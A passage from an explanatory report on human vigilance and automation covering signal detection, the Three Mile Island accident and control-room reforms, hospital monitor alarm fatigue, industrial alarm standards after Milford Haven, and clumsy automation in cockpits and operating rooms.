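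Gawron reports that training with fewer signals reduced the decline among new operators. But people trained with frequent signals perform better afterwards, whatever the later rate, according to See. Both could be true if frequent signals in training make people more willing to report signals at first and they lose only part of that willingness. Expectations alone don't explain why half an hour's rest restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers, since rest doesn't change what someone has learned about how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate conclude that several causes operate at once and that their relative importance depends on the task, which fits the evidence better than any single explanation.

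### Skilled people in real jobs

Most of these experiments used simple displays, meaningless signals and people with no stake in the result. An experienced radiologist looking for cancer is in a very different position. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four that tested it in real work.

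Two of the four concerned radar. In the older one, detection declined after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft, but the brief report did not give the number of operators. In the other, researchers added simulated aircraft to the live display used by 16 air-defence operators and found no overall decline, though See notes that there was a decline on the midnight shift. The breast-cancer researchers then studied specialists reading mammograms in ordinary practice and also found no decline. The specialists raised fewer false alarms as they went on, and the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly.

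See replies that the results of realistic studies have not differed significantly from the laboratory findings. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty became slower to detect targets, and the researchers recommended limiting the duty to an hour or less. In a ship's bridge simulator, 30 officers kept four-hour watches for eight days, and they reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end of each watch than at the start. However, the officers' scores came from a separate attention test, so they show that the officers became less alert, not that they missed any ships. Both studies were also simulations, so they only partly answer the objection.

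Practice may account for some of the difference. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could do a detection task automatically, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Performance declined as usual on tasks that still needed deliberate attention.

But steady performance can still be poor. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, yet they missed signals throughout. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that airport screeners detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report them. For skilled workers, the evidence that rarity causes misses is stronger than the evidence that performance declines steadily during a shift. Safety drivers in automated cars and developers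 approving an AI agent's mostly harmless commands also face the difficulty of catching rare problems.

### Remedies

Rest has the strongest support from laboratory studies. Mackworth's half-hour break helped, and in a later clock experiment a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Employers can get a similar effect by rotating staff, and the screeners in the baggage study normally worked for only 20 minutes at a time. But the task people rotate to matters. In one simulated workplace, people alternated hour-long watches with data entry over three 12-hour days. They became more drowsy and strained, especially when the data entry was heavy.

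Feedback helps too, but it is hard to provide in most real jobs because nobody knows which signals the watcher missed. In a 40-minute air-traffic simulation, people who received feedback detected more potential collisions, and their performance declined less steeply. Even false feedback can improve performance, which suggests that feedback works mainly by motivating people. Its benefits can disappear when it stops. The performance of people who had received continuous feedback early in a watch declined more after they lost it than that of people who had received it only some of the time.

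Artificial signals avoid this problem. Airports insert pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. This makes threats less rare, and screeners learn at once whether they caught an inserted one. In simulated sonar work, Mackie and colleagues found that even one artificial signal an hour led to faster detection. With four an hour, operators showed no decline over four-hour watches on four consecutive nights, while a comparison group got worse.

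The method works less well for signals that are hard to fake. Donald added artificial incidents to security-camera video watched by 73 people and found signs of better attention, but the effect was not statistically significant. Inserting a convincing suspicious action into moving video is harder than inserting a gun into a still image. Gawron also warns that false signals are like crying wolf and can mislead operators about the state of the system.

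Employers can instead reward detection more heavily. In a 1997 experiment, See and colleagues did this with a points system and a $25 prize. Both hits and false alarms rose, as signal detection theory predicts when people require less evidence before reporting a signal. This is worthwhile only if checking the extra false alarms takes little time and money.

A second watcher can catch what the first one misses. In a study by Garcia and colleagues, pairs who worked separately on the same display found 25% more targets than people working alone, when a report from either person counted. Working independently seems to matter, since in an earlier experiment three people in isolation did better between them than three who sat together and shared a response switch. But adding a watcher requires extra staff and may double the number of false alarms, which is one reason designers often prefer an automatic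 alarm.

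## Three Mile Island and the redesign of nuclear control rooms

Automatic alarms can overwhelm the people who rely on them. On 28 March 1979, about a hundred alarms went off within minutes at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, as its second reactor began to lose cooling water. Roughly half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the accident changed how American nuclear plants lay out control rooms and train operators.

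The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, took testimony from the crew. Its report records in unusual detail what they believed during the accident and why.

### A valve that stayed open

The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept the water from boiling. This water passed its heat to a separate supply, called feedwater, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with a cushion of steam above it, kept the reactor's pressure steady.

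At 36 seconds past four in the morning, the feedwater pumps stopped. At first, the automatic systems worked as designed. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let off pressure. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction, though radioactive material in the fuel kept producing about 6% as much heat as before.

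The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. The operators could have stopped the leak at any time by closing a backup valve in the same line, but they didn't know that water was leaking.

The crew thought the relief valve had closed because a light on the panel seemed to show that it had. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the signal to close had gone out. The signal and the valve's position matched as long as the valve worked, so the operators had little reason to distinguish between them.

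They had a second problem. Emergency pumps had started to replace the lost feedwater, and an operator saw that they were running. But a valve was closed on each of the two lines, so no water got through. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. After eight minutes someone noticed the closed valves, and operator Craig Faust opened them. The commission concluded that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome but added to the confusion.

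### Why the crew cut the emergency cooling

Two minutes into the accident, with the reactor's pressure dropping, two pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. If he had left them alone, the accident would have remained minor.

Frederick saw the water level in the pressurizer rising quickly. No instrument measured the level in the reactor itself, so operators inferred it from the pressurizer, which is a sound inference when the system is intact. Their training had taught them never to let the system "go solid", which means filling the pressurizer completely and losing the steam cushion. Water barely compresses, so the pressure in a solid system is hard to control and can damage it. Devanney notes in *TMI Lessons* that all four men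 on duty were Navy veterans, and naval reactor training stressed the same danger. Frederick told the commission that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive".

The water level in the pressurizer was a misleading measure of how much water was in the reactor, because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. About five and a half minutes into the accident, pressure had fallen enough that the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water from the reactor up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was emptying. The crew concluded that there was too much water and began draining some.

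The commission thought falling pressure combined with a steady temperature should have alerted the crew to a leak. But George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived 45 minutes into the accident, testified that he had never seen the pressurizer level so high with the pressure so low. The crew had not seen this combination in training either, because the manufacturer's simulator could not reproduce it. Their mental model of the plant, or working understanding of how it behaved and why, did not include a leak that raised the pressurizer level.

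### Two hours of clues

Over the next two hours there were several more signs of a leak. The crew had an explanation or a response for each:

| What the crew observed | What they thought or did | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's drain pipe was well above 200°F, which one procedure gave as a sign of an open valve | The pipe often read close to 200°F because of a small leak, and they expected it to cool slowly after the valve had opened | Steam and hot water were still escaping |
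| More than six feet of water had collected in the sump of the reactor building | They did not know its source, so they stopped pumping it out in case it was radioactive | The tank that caught the valve's discharge had overflowed |
| Temperature and pressure rose in the reactor building | They turned on coolers and fans | Steam was filling the building |
| The four main coolant pumps shook violently | They shut the pumps down to protect them and the piping | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

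Most of these responses made sense individually. The last did the most harm because it stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

The panel did not separate important alarms from trivial ones, so the alarms did not help the crew put the clues together. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust told the commission. The printer's log of each alarm in order might have helped, but the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed.

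Someone closed the backup valve at 6:22, but it is not clear whose idea it was. Leland Rogers, the manufacturer's representative, had asked about the valve in a conference call shortly after six. Frederick once credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, and another time said that the crew had run out of other things to try. Two of these three accounts involve someone who had not spent two hours believing that the system was too full. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required each shift to have a technical adviser, an engineer who could stand back from the controls and consider the plant as a whole.

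Closing the valve did not end the accident. The operators waited almost another hour before turning the injection pumps back on, and then ran them at full flow for only 18 minutes. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above water.

### Was it operator error?

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the accident would have been insignificant if the crew had kept the emergency cooling on. Other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause, but the Commission did not think the crew's error explained the accident. It blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents.

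In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor, like the one at Three Mile Island, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators saw the pressurizer level rise and cut the emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the leak in time. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memorandum that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company had still not sent them when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later. Since two crews at different plants made the same mistake, the cause was probably something they shared, such as their training, and replacing the individual operators would not have fixed it.

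That does not settle who should have acted on the warning. Devanney considers the official reports factual but says they "tread very lightly when it comes to accountability".

### New displays, procedures and training

The NRC required the simplest repair, an indicator connected to the valve itself instead of to the command. It also made plants review their whole control rooms and install a safety parameter display, a console that shows the most important measurements in one place. According to the NRC's *Task I.D*, the aim was to give operators better information for preventing accidents and coping with them. One early review, GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980), recommended changes to the control room of the undamaged reactor next door. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of automation, was among the experts who testified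 about that review.

Emergency procedures changed more fundamentally. The old ones were organised by event, so an operator had to work out what had gone wrong before choosing which procedure to follow, and a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong procedure. The new ones start from symptoms. Operators check a short list of safety functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and cooling the core, and restore any that are failing, even if they do not yet know the cause.

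For example, the crew at Three Mile Island would have had to compare the water's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure before reducing the injection. This would have shown that the water was boiling or about to boil. They could then have kept the pumps on without suspecting the relief valve.

This removes the need for an early diagnosis, but somebody still has to find the leak eventually. The approach also depends on the designers having listed the right functions and on accurate instruments. Bainbridge's objection that written procedures cannot cover every case still applies, but less strongly, because many different faults produce the same few symptoms.

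The NRC also eventually required simulators that match the operators' own plant, so that crews could practise on the same panels and see realistic responses. Bainbridge recommended something similar for rare faults.

Two documents set out what the NRC's reviewers look for. NUREG-0700, first published in 1981, covers the finished displays, controls and alarms. NUREG-0711, from 1994, covers the design process. A company has to show how it learned from similar plants, divided functions between people and machines, analysed the tasks, set the number of staff, and tested the design with crews.

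This guidance is detailed, but the evidence behind it is weaker than that detail suggests. *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, a report from the NRC's research office by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports that much of the evidence comes from other fields, such as aviation and defence, and from qualitative experience at plants. Only a limited amount comes from experiments in a nuclear setting.

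### Computerised procedures

The main reason for automating existing American plants is now cost. In *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization*, Kovesdi (2023) writes that these plants are becoming less competitive with other sources of electricity and need to spend less on operation and maintenance.

Operators in a digital control room follow procedures on screens. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes software that can keep the operator's place in a procedure, check that they have selected the right component, do calculations and offer only the steps that apply in the current conditions. A separate kind of program, an operator support system, diagnoses faults and recommends actions but leaves the crew to carry them out.

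Such software prevents slips like skipping a line. But an operator who sees only the applicable steps has to trust the program to select them correctly, and the selection depends on sensors and logic that the operator may not see. An error there could be as hard to notice as the stuck valve. Showing operators more of how the program selects steps might help, but the evidence is mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on the best-known model for doing this, which came from military research, and found inconsistent effects on performance and mostly weak effects on workload.

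Watkins and colleagues tested how much of an emergency procedure the automation should carry out. People acted as reactor operators in three-person crews on a simulator. In one condition the automation needed the operator's consent before acting, and in the other it went ahead unless the operator objected. The second arrangement sped up responses on only some tasks. It did not consistently reduce workload and in some scenarios increased it, particularly on simpler tasks, possibly because an operator with limited time to object has to keep up with the machine's pace. These mixed results support Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting performance from the degree of automation.

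More reliable automation still needs a capable operator. In *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) conclude from the literature that operators become less likely to recognise a failure as automation becomes more reliable. They assume that designers will want the most reliable automation anyway, so they look to displays and training to offset this effect.

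### How many operators?

NRC rules have long used a table to set the minimum crew. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift, all individually licensed. The table only covers plants with up to three reactors, and the NRC did not design it for a plant with a dozen small ones.

NuScale, an American company, designed such a plant, with up to twelve small reactors run from a single control room. It built a simulator of the control room and tested crews in deliberately demanding scenarios, with problems in several reactors at once. Observers checked whether the crews completed the important tasks in time, and measured their workload and situation awareness. NuScale first proposed six licensed operators, but in 2021 the NRC accepted a plan for three.

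This is a better way to set crew size than extending the old table, because it measures people doing the work. However, a crew that knows it is being tested expects something to go wrong. In normal operation, three people may watch twelve reactors for months without a fault, and the test gives little evidence of how well they would then notice and understand one.

Under the older rules, such plants needed an exemption. In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a set of rules that companies may use instead. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53 lets companies base the number of licensed operators on analysis of their own plant. If a design can meet the safety criteria in an accident without human action, the plant's operators will work under a general licence instead of individual ones, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory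 Framework*.

### The case for better hardware

That provision reflects a common view among reactor engineers that safety has improved mainly through hardware, and that the best answer to operator error is a reactor that needs no operators in an emergency. Newer designs rely on passive cooling, which uses gravity and the natural circulation of warm water instead of pumps. The Westinghouse AP1000, for example, can cool its core for 72 hours after an accident without any action by the crew. At Three Mile Island, the automatic injection was working until an operator turned it down. An indicator that showed the valve's true position might have prevented the accident without any change in training.

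The Kemeny commission drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same events. It thought the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures, and that the fundamental problems concerned people. Accident statistics can't show which view is right, because American plants improved their hardware, procedures and training in the same years, and core meltdowns are too rare for anyone to measure the effect of each change.

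The engineers have the stronger case for the first hours of an emergency. If a crew does not have to diagnose a fault in five minutes and has no reason to switch the cooling off, it cannot cause a meltdown by diagnosing the fault wrongly. But passive systems usually still have valves and still need people to maintain them. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had a passive condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. When the tsunami of 2011 cut the power, the condenser's valves closed and the control room lost the instruments that showed their position. As at Three Mile Island, people did not know whether a valve was open, and managers believed for hours that the condenser was working.

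### AI in nuclear plants

In 2023 the NRC published a plan for dealing with AI that includes its own short scale of autonomy. The scale runs from a program that gives information to a person who decides, at the lowest level, to one that decides and acts without human intervention, at the highest.

The AI that American plants have adopted most widely is near the bottom of this scale. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, a virtual assistant developed with industry bodies, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). It is meant to help staff find what they need in decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance, as Patel (2026) reports in *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?*. By October, nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI tools and most had accepted,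 according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Such an assistant could have been valuable in 1979 if it had found the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum. It could also give a wrong answer that sounds right, so staff need time to check the original document and the habit of doing so.

Automatic control of the reactor itself is at an earlier stage. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the United States. They used a small research reactor, which has far less heat to remove after a shutdown than a power plant does.

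The rules for larger plants are changing at the same time. Under an executive order, the NRC is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects on safety. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposed changes to licensing and oversight would also cover existing plants. Many of these plants still have control rooms that their owners reviewed and modified after Three Mile Island.

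## Hospital alarms and devices that add work at busy moments

The crew at Three Mile Island had too many alarms during an emergency, but hospital staff often have too many on ordinary days. In intensive care, a bedside monitor tracks each patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a measurement passes a limit or when its software detects an abnormal rhythm.

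*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a case made public in 2010. A patient in a prestigious American hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Alarm fatigue means that staff, even when well rested, respond to alarms more slowly or not at all after being exposed to many false or unimportant ones.

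### A month of alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. Software stored each alarm with the signals that triggered it and the alarm limits set at the time. Earlier researchers had counted only audible alarms, but Drew and colleagues also counted silent on-screen messages because nurses notice these and have to decide whether to act on them.

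The total was 2,558,760 alarms. The hospital had already silenced many that it considered unimportant, so staff could hear 381,560 of them. That is 187 audible alarms a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms. They examined the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in all seven available leads, which are like views of the heart from different angles. Where necessary they also checked blood pressure and oxygen readings. In a test on 300 alarms, pairs of them agreed 95% of the time. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false:

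| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic activity, no effective heartbeat) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (moderate rhythm from the lower chambers) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

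One patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms. The software often missed this patient's heartbeats because they were faint in six of the seven leads, although the seventh showed them clearly. This patient alone doesn't explain the result, because even if all 5,725 alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too.

Movement caused many of the others. Brushing teeth, for example, can look like a lethal rhythm in six leads and leave the seventh clean. The bedside screen showed only two leads, so a nurse could easily miss the clean one. Heartbeats were visible in at least one lead during 91% of the false asystole alarms, so software that used all seven leads could have avoided most of them.

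True alarms were often no more useful than false ones. The monitors produced 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Guidelines recommend treating this rhythm in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds, and only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted that long. But all 12 were life-threatening, so the hospital could not switch the alarm off.

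### Rare events and false alarms

Better software would help, but a good detector still gives mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare enough. Suppose that one in every 1,000 checks by a monitor coincides with a dangerous event. The monitor detects 95% of real events, which is its sensitivity, and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks when nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks:

- 100 coincide with a real event, and the monitor sounds an alarm for 95 of them.
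- 99,900 do not, and the monitor sounds an alarm for 4,995 of them.

Staff hear 5,090 alarms, and only 95 of them, or 1.9%, are real. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × event rate) ÷ [sensitivity × event rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − event rate)]

With the same monitor, 68% of alarms would be real if one check in ten coincided with an event. For rare events, raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, because nearly all the alarms come from the 99,900 checks when nothing is wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would make 8.7% of alarms real, and cutting it to about 0.1% would make half of them real.

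A manufacturer can lower the false-alarm rate by making the monitor require stronger evidence, but this stricter criterion, as it is called in signal detection theory, also makes the monitor miss more real events. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately choose settings that produce many false alarms. The only way to reduce both kinds of error is to give the software better information, such as the signals from the unused leads.

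The calculation treats every check as separate, but false and unnecessary alarms in San Francisco came in clusters. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm that staff already knew about, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, at or above the standard upper limit of 130. This patient's monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour over six days. Raising the limit to 150 and replacing the alarm for the known rhythm with a silent message would have removed thousands of alarms without a better detector.

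### Which alarms to answer

A nurse looking after two of these beds for twelve hours would hear about 187 alarms. Spending one minute on each would take just over three hours away from giving medicines and other care. Whether an alarm is worth answering depends on how likely it is to be real and how much a response would help. A third of the asystole alarms were real, and a patient without a heartbeat needs help immediately. Only 5% of the alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm were real, and guidelines call for no treatment even then. Ignoring some alarms is reasonable if staff can tell which ones they are ignoring. Developers have a similar problem when an AI agent repeatedly asks permission to run harmless commands.

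Experiments suggest that when people can't tell true alarms from false ones, they respond less sensibly, by answering roughly the proportion that are true. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave students a task to do while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% of the students responded this way, which psychologists call probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they answered about a quarter of them.

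Answering alarms at random, at the same rate as they turn out to be true, is a poor strategy. If 25 of 100 identical alarms are true, someone who answers 25 at random will catch about six real events and waste about 19 checks. Answering every alarm would be better if catching an event is worth more than three wasted checks, and answering none would be better if it is worth less. Nurses rarely have to choose at random, though, because they know their patients and can glance at a screen. A nurse who answers a quarter of the alarms may be choosing the real ones.

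Hospital evidence on delay is harder to interpret. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed by only one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while responses to low-severity alarms slowed by one second for about every five.

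This looks more like sensible prioritising than general numbness to alarms. But the analysis compares busier hours with quieter ones, and hours with more alarms may also have more patients, which would slow staff down anyway. It also can't show the effect of years spent working among alarms, since everyone in those departments had that experience. In 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues studied the question more directly by filming nurses in a children's hospital. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. This supports alarm fatigue, but it is also a correlation, and researchers still don't agree on how to measure the condition.

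### Reducing the number of alarms

Hospitals can remove many of their alarms by changing the settings. In 2014 Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported that audible alarms on a heart ward in Boston had fallen by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. The ward had changed its standard heart-rate limits and replaced warnings that stopped by themselves with alarms that a nurse had to view and act on. That year Christopher Dandoy and colleagues reported that alarms fell from 180 per patient per day to 40 on a children's transplant unit, where staff reviewed each child's limits and replaced the electrodes daily.

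Short delays can also help, because many abnormal readings correct themselves. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis by Welch in which waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 would have prevented 70% of alarms. In their own data, they calculated that a ten-second delay would have prevented 85% of the alarms for true episodes of ventricular tachycardia. A 30-second delay would have been too long, because every episode that lasted 30 seconds was a cardiac arrest. These figures come from replaying old recordings, so they measure how many alarms a delay would prevent but not how it would affect patients.

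Silencing one kind of alarm may only slightly reduce the number that sound. After the study, the San Francisco hospital changed its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm to a silent message. It expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total.

Adjusting the limits for each patient could achieve more, but somebody has to remember to do it. In San Francisco, nurses often left the standard limits in place, and only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on. Drew and colleagues wanted the monitor to prompt the nurse instead, for example by suggesting a higher limit when a patient's average heart rate was above the current one. That would probably reduce repeated alarms, but each prompt would interrupt the nurse, and a nurse who accepted every prompt without thinking could raise a limit that should have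 stayed the same.

Recent research has focused on the staff. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) examined two intensive care units before and after a change that gave nurses more authority, because in most Israeli hospitals only physicians could set alarm limits. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of adding a reminder to an existing set of alarm-management practices, with 62 nurses in the intervention group and 53 in the control group. Neither study assigned staff at random.

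In a review by Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, programmes that combine several measures are linked to safer monitoring and fewer alarms that need no action. The evidence for fewer alarms is fairly convincing, since a fall of 89% is unlikely to be chance. Safety is much harder to establish, because a hospital would need to study very many patients to detect a small increase in missed emergencies.

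### Milford Haven and industrial limits

Chemical plants faced the same problem, and a disaster led their engineers to set numerical limits. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and overflowed into pipework meant for gas. The pipework broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, and the explosion injured 26 people.

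*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a barrage of alarms over the five hours before the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, one every two to three seconds, and had little chance of working out from them that a vessel was overfilling.

The best-known guidance that followed came from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, which first published its guide in 1999. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), is still a standard reference. Slides from the chemical engineers' professional body, IChemE (2021), compare EEMUA's targets with those of the international standard IEC 62682. In normal operation, EEMUA recommends fewer than one alarm every ten minutes, and the international standard considers one every ten minutes acceptable. After something goes wrong, the target is fewer than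 ten in the first ten minutes. By comparison, a nurse with two average beds in San Francisco would have heard an alarm about every four minutes on an ordinary day.

But an average can hide a flood of alarms, and a plant can meet a target by deleting useful ones. HSE also says that each alarm should have a defined response. Many hospital alarms would fail that test. About a third of all the alarms at the San Francisco hospital, 854,901, were for extra heartbeats. In the 1960s doctors thought these beats led to lethal rhythms and treated them with drugs. In 1989 a large trial found more deaths among patients who took such drugs than among those who took a placebo. Doctors stopped routinely treating the beats, but the monitors kept the alarm. The hospital had silenced the alarm but not removed it, because extra beats can occasionally warn of a dangerous reaction to a drug.

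In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. argue against reducing alarms by blocking those that have already gone off, because this deprives operators of information. In their experiment, people picked out target alarms equally well whether these made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, but the speed at which alarms arrived did affect detection. The experiment doesn't show that false alarms are harmless, because all three shares are low and looking for a target is different from deciding whether to leave other work to answer an alarm. Their advice to define alarms better from the start is consistent with the HSE's principle, and following it would have removed the alarms that had no response.

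### Clumsy automation

Some alarms are most likely to sound when staff are least able to deal with them. Anaesthetists have described a heart-monitor alarm that went off whenever the surgeon used an electrical cutting tool, and alarms for disconnected equipment that sounded while they were busy with a patient who was waking up.

The psychologist Earl Wiener had noticed a similar problem in airliners. He called it clumsy automation, meaning automation that lightens work in quiet periods and adds to it in busy ones. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload.

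During the cruise, an aircraft's flight management computer follows the planned route with little help, but the pilots have little else to do then anyway. Near the airport, an air traffic controller may assign a different runway. The crew then has to enter a new route while descending, talking to the controller and watching for other aircraft. If the computer saves 30 minutes of work in the cruise and adds three minutes during the descent, it reduces total workload but makes the busiest part of the flight busier.

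*Human factors of the high technology cockpit* describes a related change, from physical work to planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. In a later simulator experiment, volunteer airline pilots flew a mission in either an older DC-9 or its more automated version, the MD-88. The MD-88 crews rated their workload higher and did no better on any measure, although most differences in performance were small.

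Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, found clumsy automation in heart surgery when they observed 22 operations after a new monitoring system arrived. The system combined measurements that had previously appeared on separate devices and showed them in windows that the anaesthetist could open and arrange through menus. Anaesthetic teams had to set up a "normal" screen before every operation.

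This flexibility required attention from the anaesthetist, who had to remember where each measurement was in the menus and sometimes close one window to see another. The old devices had shown their readings side by side in fixed places. The extra steps were a minor burden while the patient was stable. But when the patient's condition changed quickly, the anaesthetist needed more information and had less time to operate the computer, so the added work fell mainly in the most demanding parts of the operation.

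The teams coped through what Cook and Woods call system tailoring and task tailoring. In system tailoring, they gave up most of the system's flexibility and kept the important measurements in a fixed layout, much as the old equipment had done. In task tailoring, they did as much of the computer work as possible in quiet periods and learned set sequences of steps so that they would not get lost in the menus.

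These adaptations made the system usable, but they also made its faults harder to see. A manager visiting the operating room would have found skilled people using the new equipment without obvious trouble. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, warn that adaptations that work in ordinary cases may fail in unusual ones. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* suggests that designers can also learn from them. For example, if every team fixes the windows in place, the designers can supply a fixed layout.

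Some of the extra effort in the study may have come from learning a new system and would have faded, and watching 22 operations cannot show whether patients did better or worse. But the teams took the trouble to settle on a fixed layout and develop routines to avoid the work, which is good evidence that they found it burdensome.

Woods and colleagues also describe an incident that combined an unhelpful alarm with a device that needed attention at a bad moment. During heart surgery, a patient's blood pressure rose, and an anaesthetist started an automatic controller to deliver a drug that would lower it. The controller measured the flow by counting drops, and it sounded an alarm because a valve in the tube was closed and no drops were falling. The anaesthetist opened the valve and restarted the controller, but it sounded the same alarm again.

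This time, someone had assembled the equipment in a way that let the drug flow freely. A continuous stream contains no separate drops, so the alarm was the same for far too much drug as for none. When the patient's blood pressure fell, the anaesthetist switched the controller off, but the drug kept flowing. The team saw that the controller was off and looked elsewhere for the cause of the low pressure. They treated the patient successfully and found the empty drug bag later.

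## Recovering when automation fails: the experiments and the dispute over them

The anaesthetists had to work out what the runaway drug controller was doing before they could correct it. People who take over a task from automation often respond more slowly, or less well, than people who have been doing it all along. Psychologists call this out-of-the-loop performance. Bainbridge predicted it in 1983 with little direct evidence, and researchers have since made automation fail on purpose to measure how people recover. They agree that recovery is often poor, but disagree about whether it gets worse as machines do more of the work and whether results from students apply to trained crews.

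### A navigation adviser that failed

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice. Some kept more control over the decisions, and others left more to the program. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

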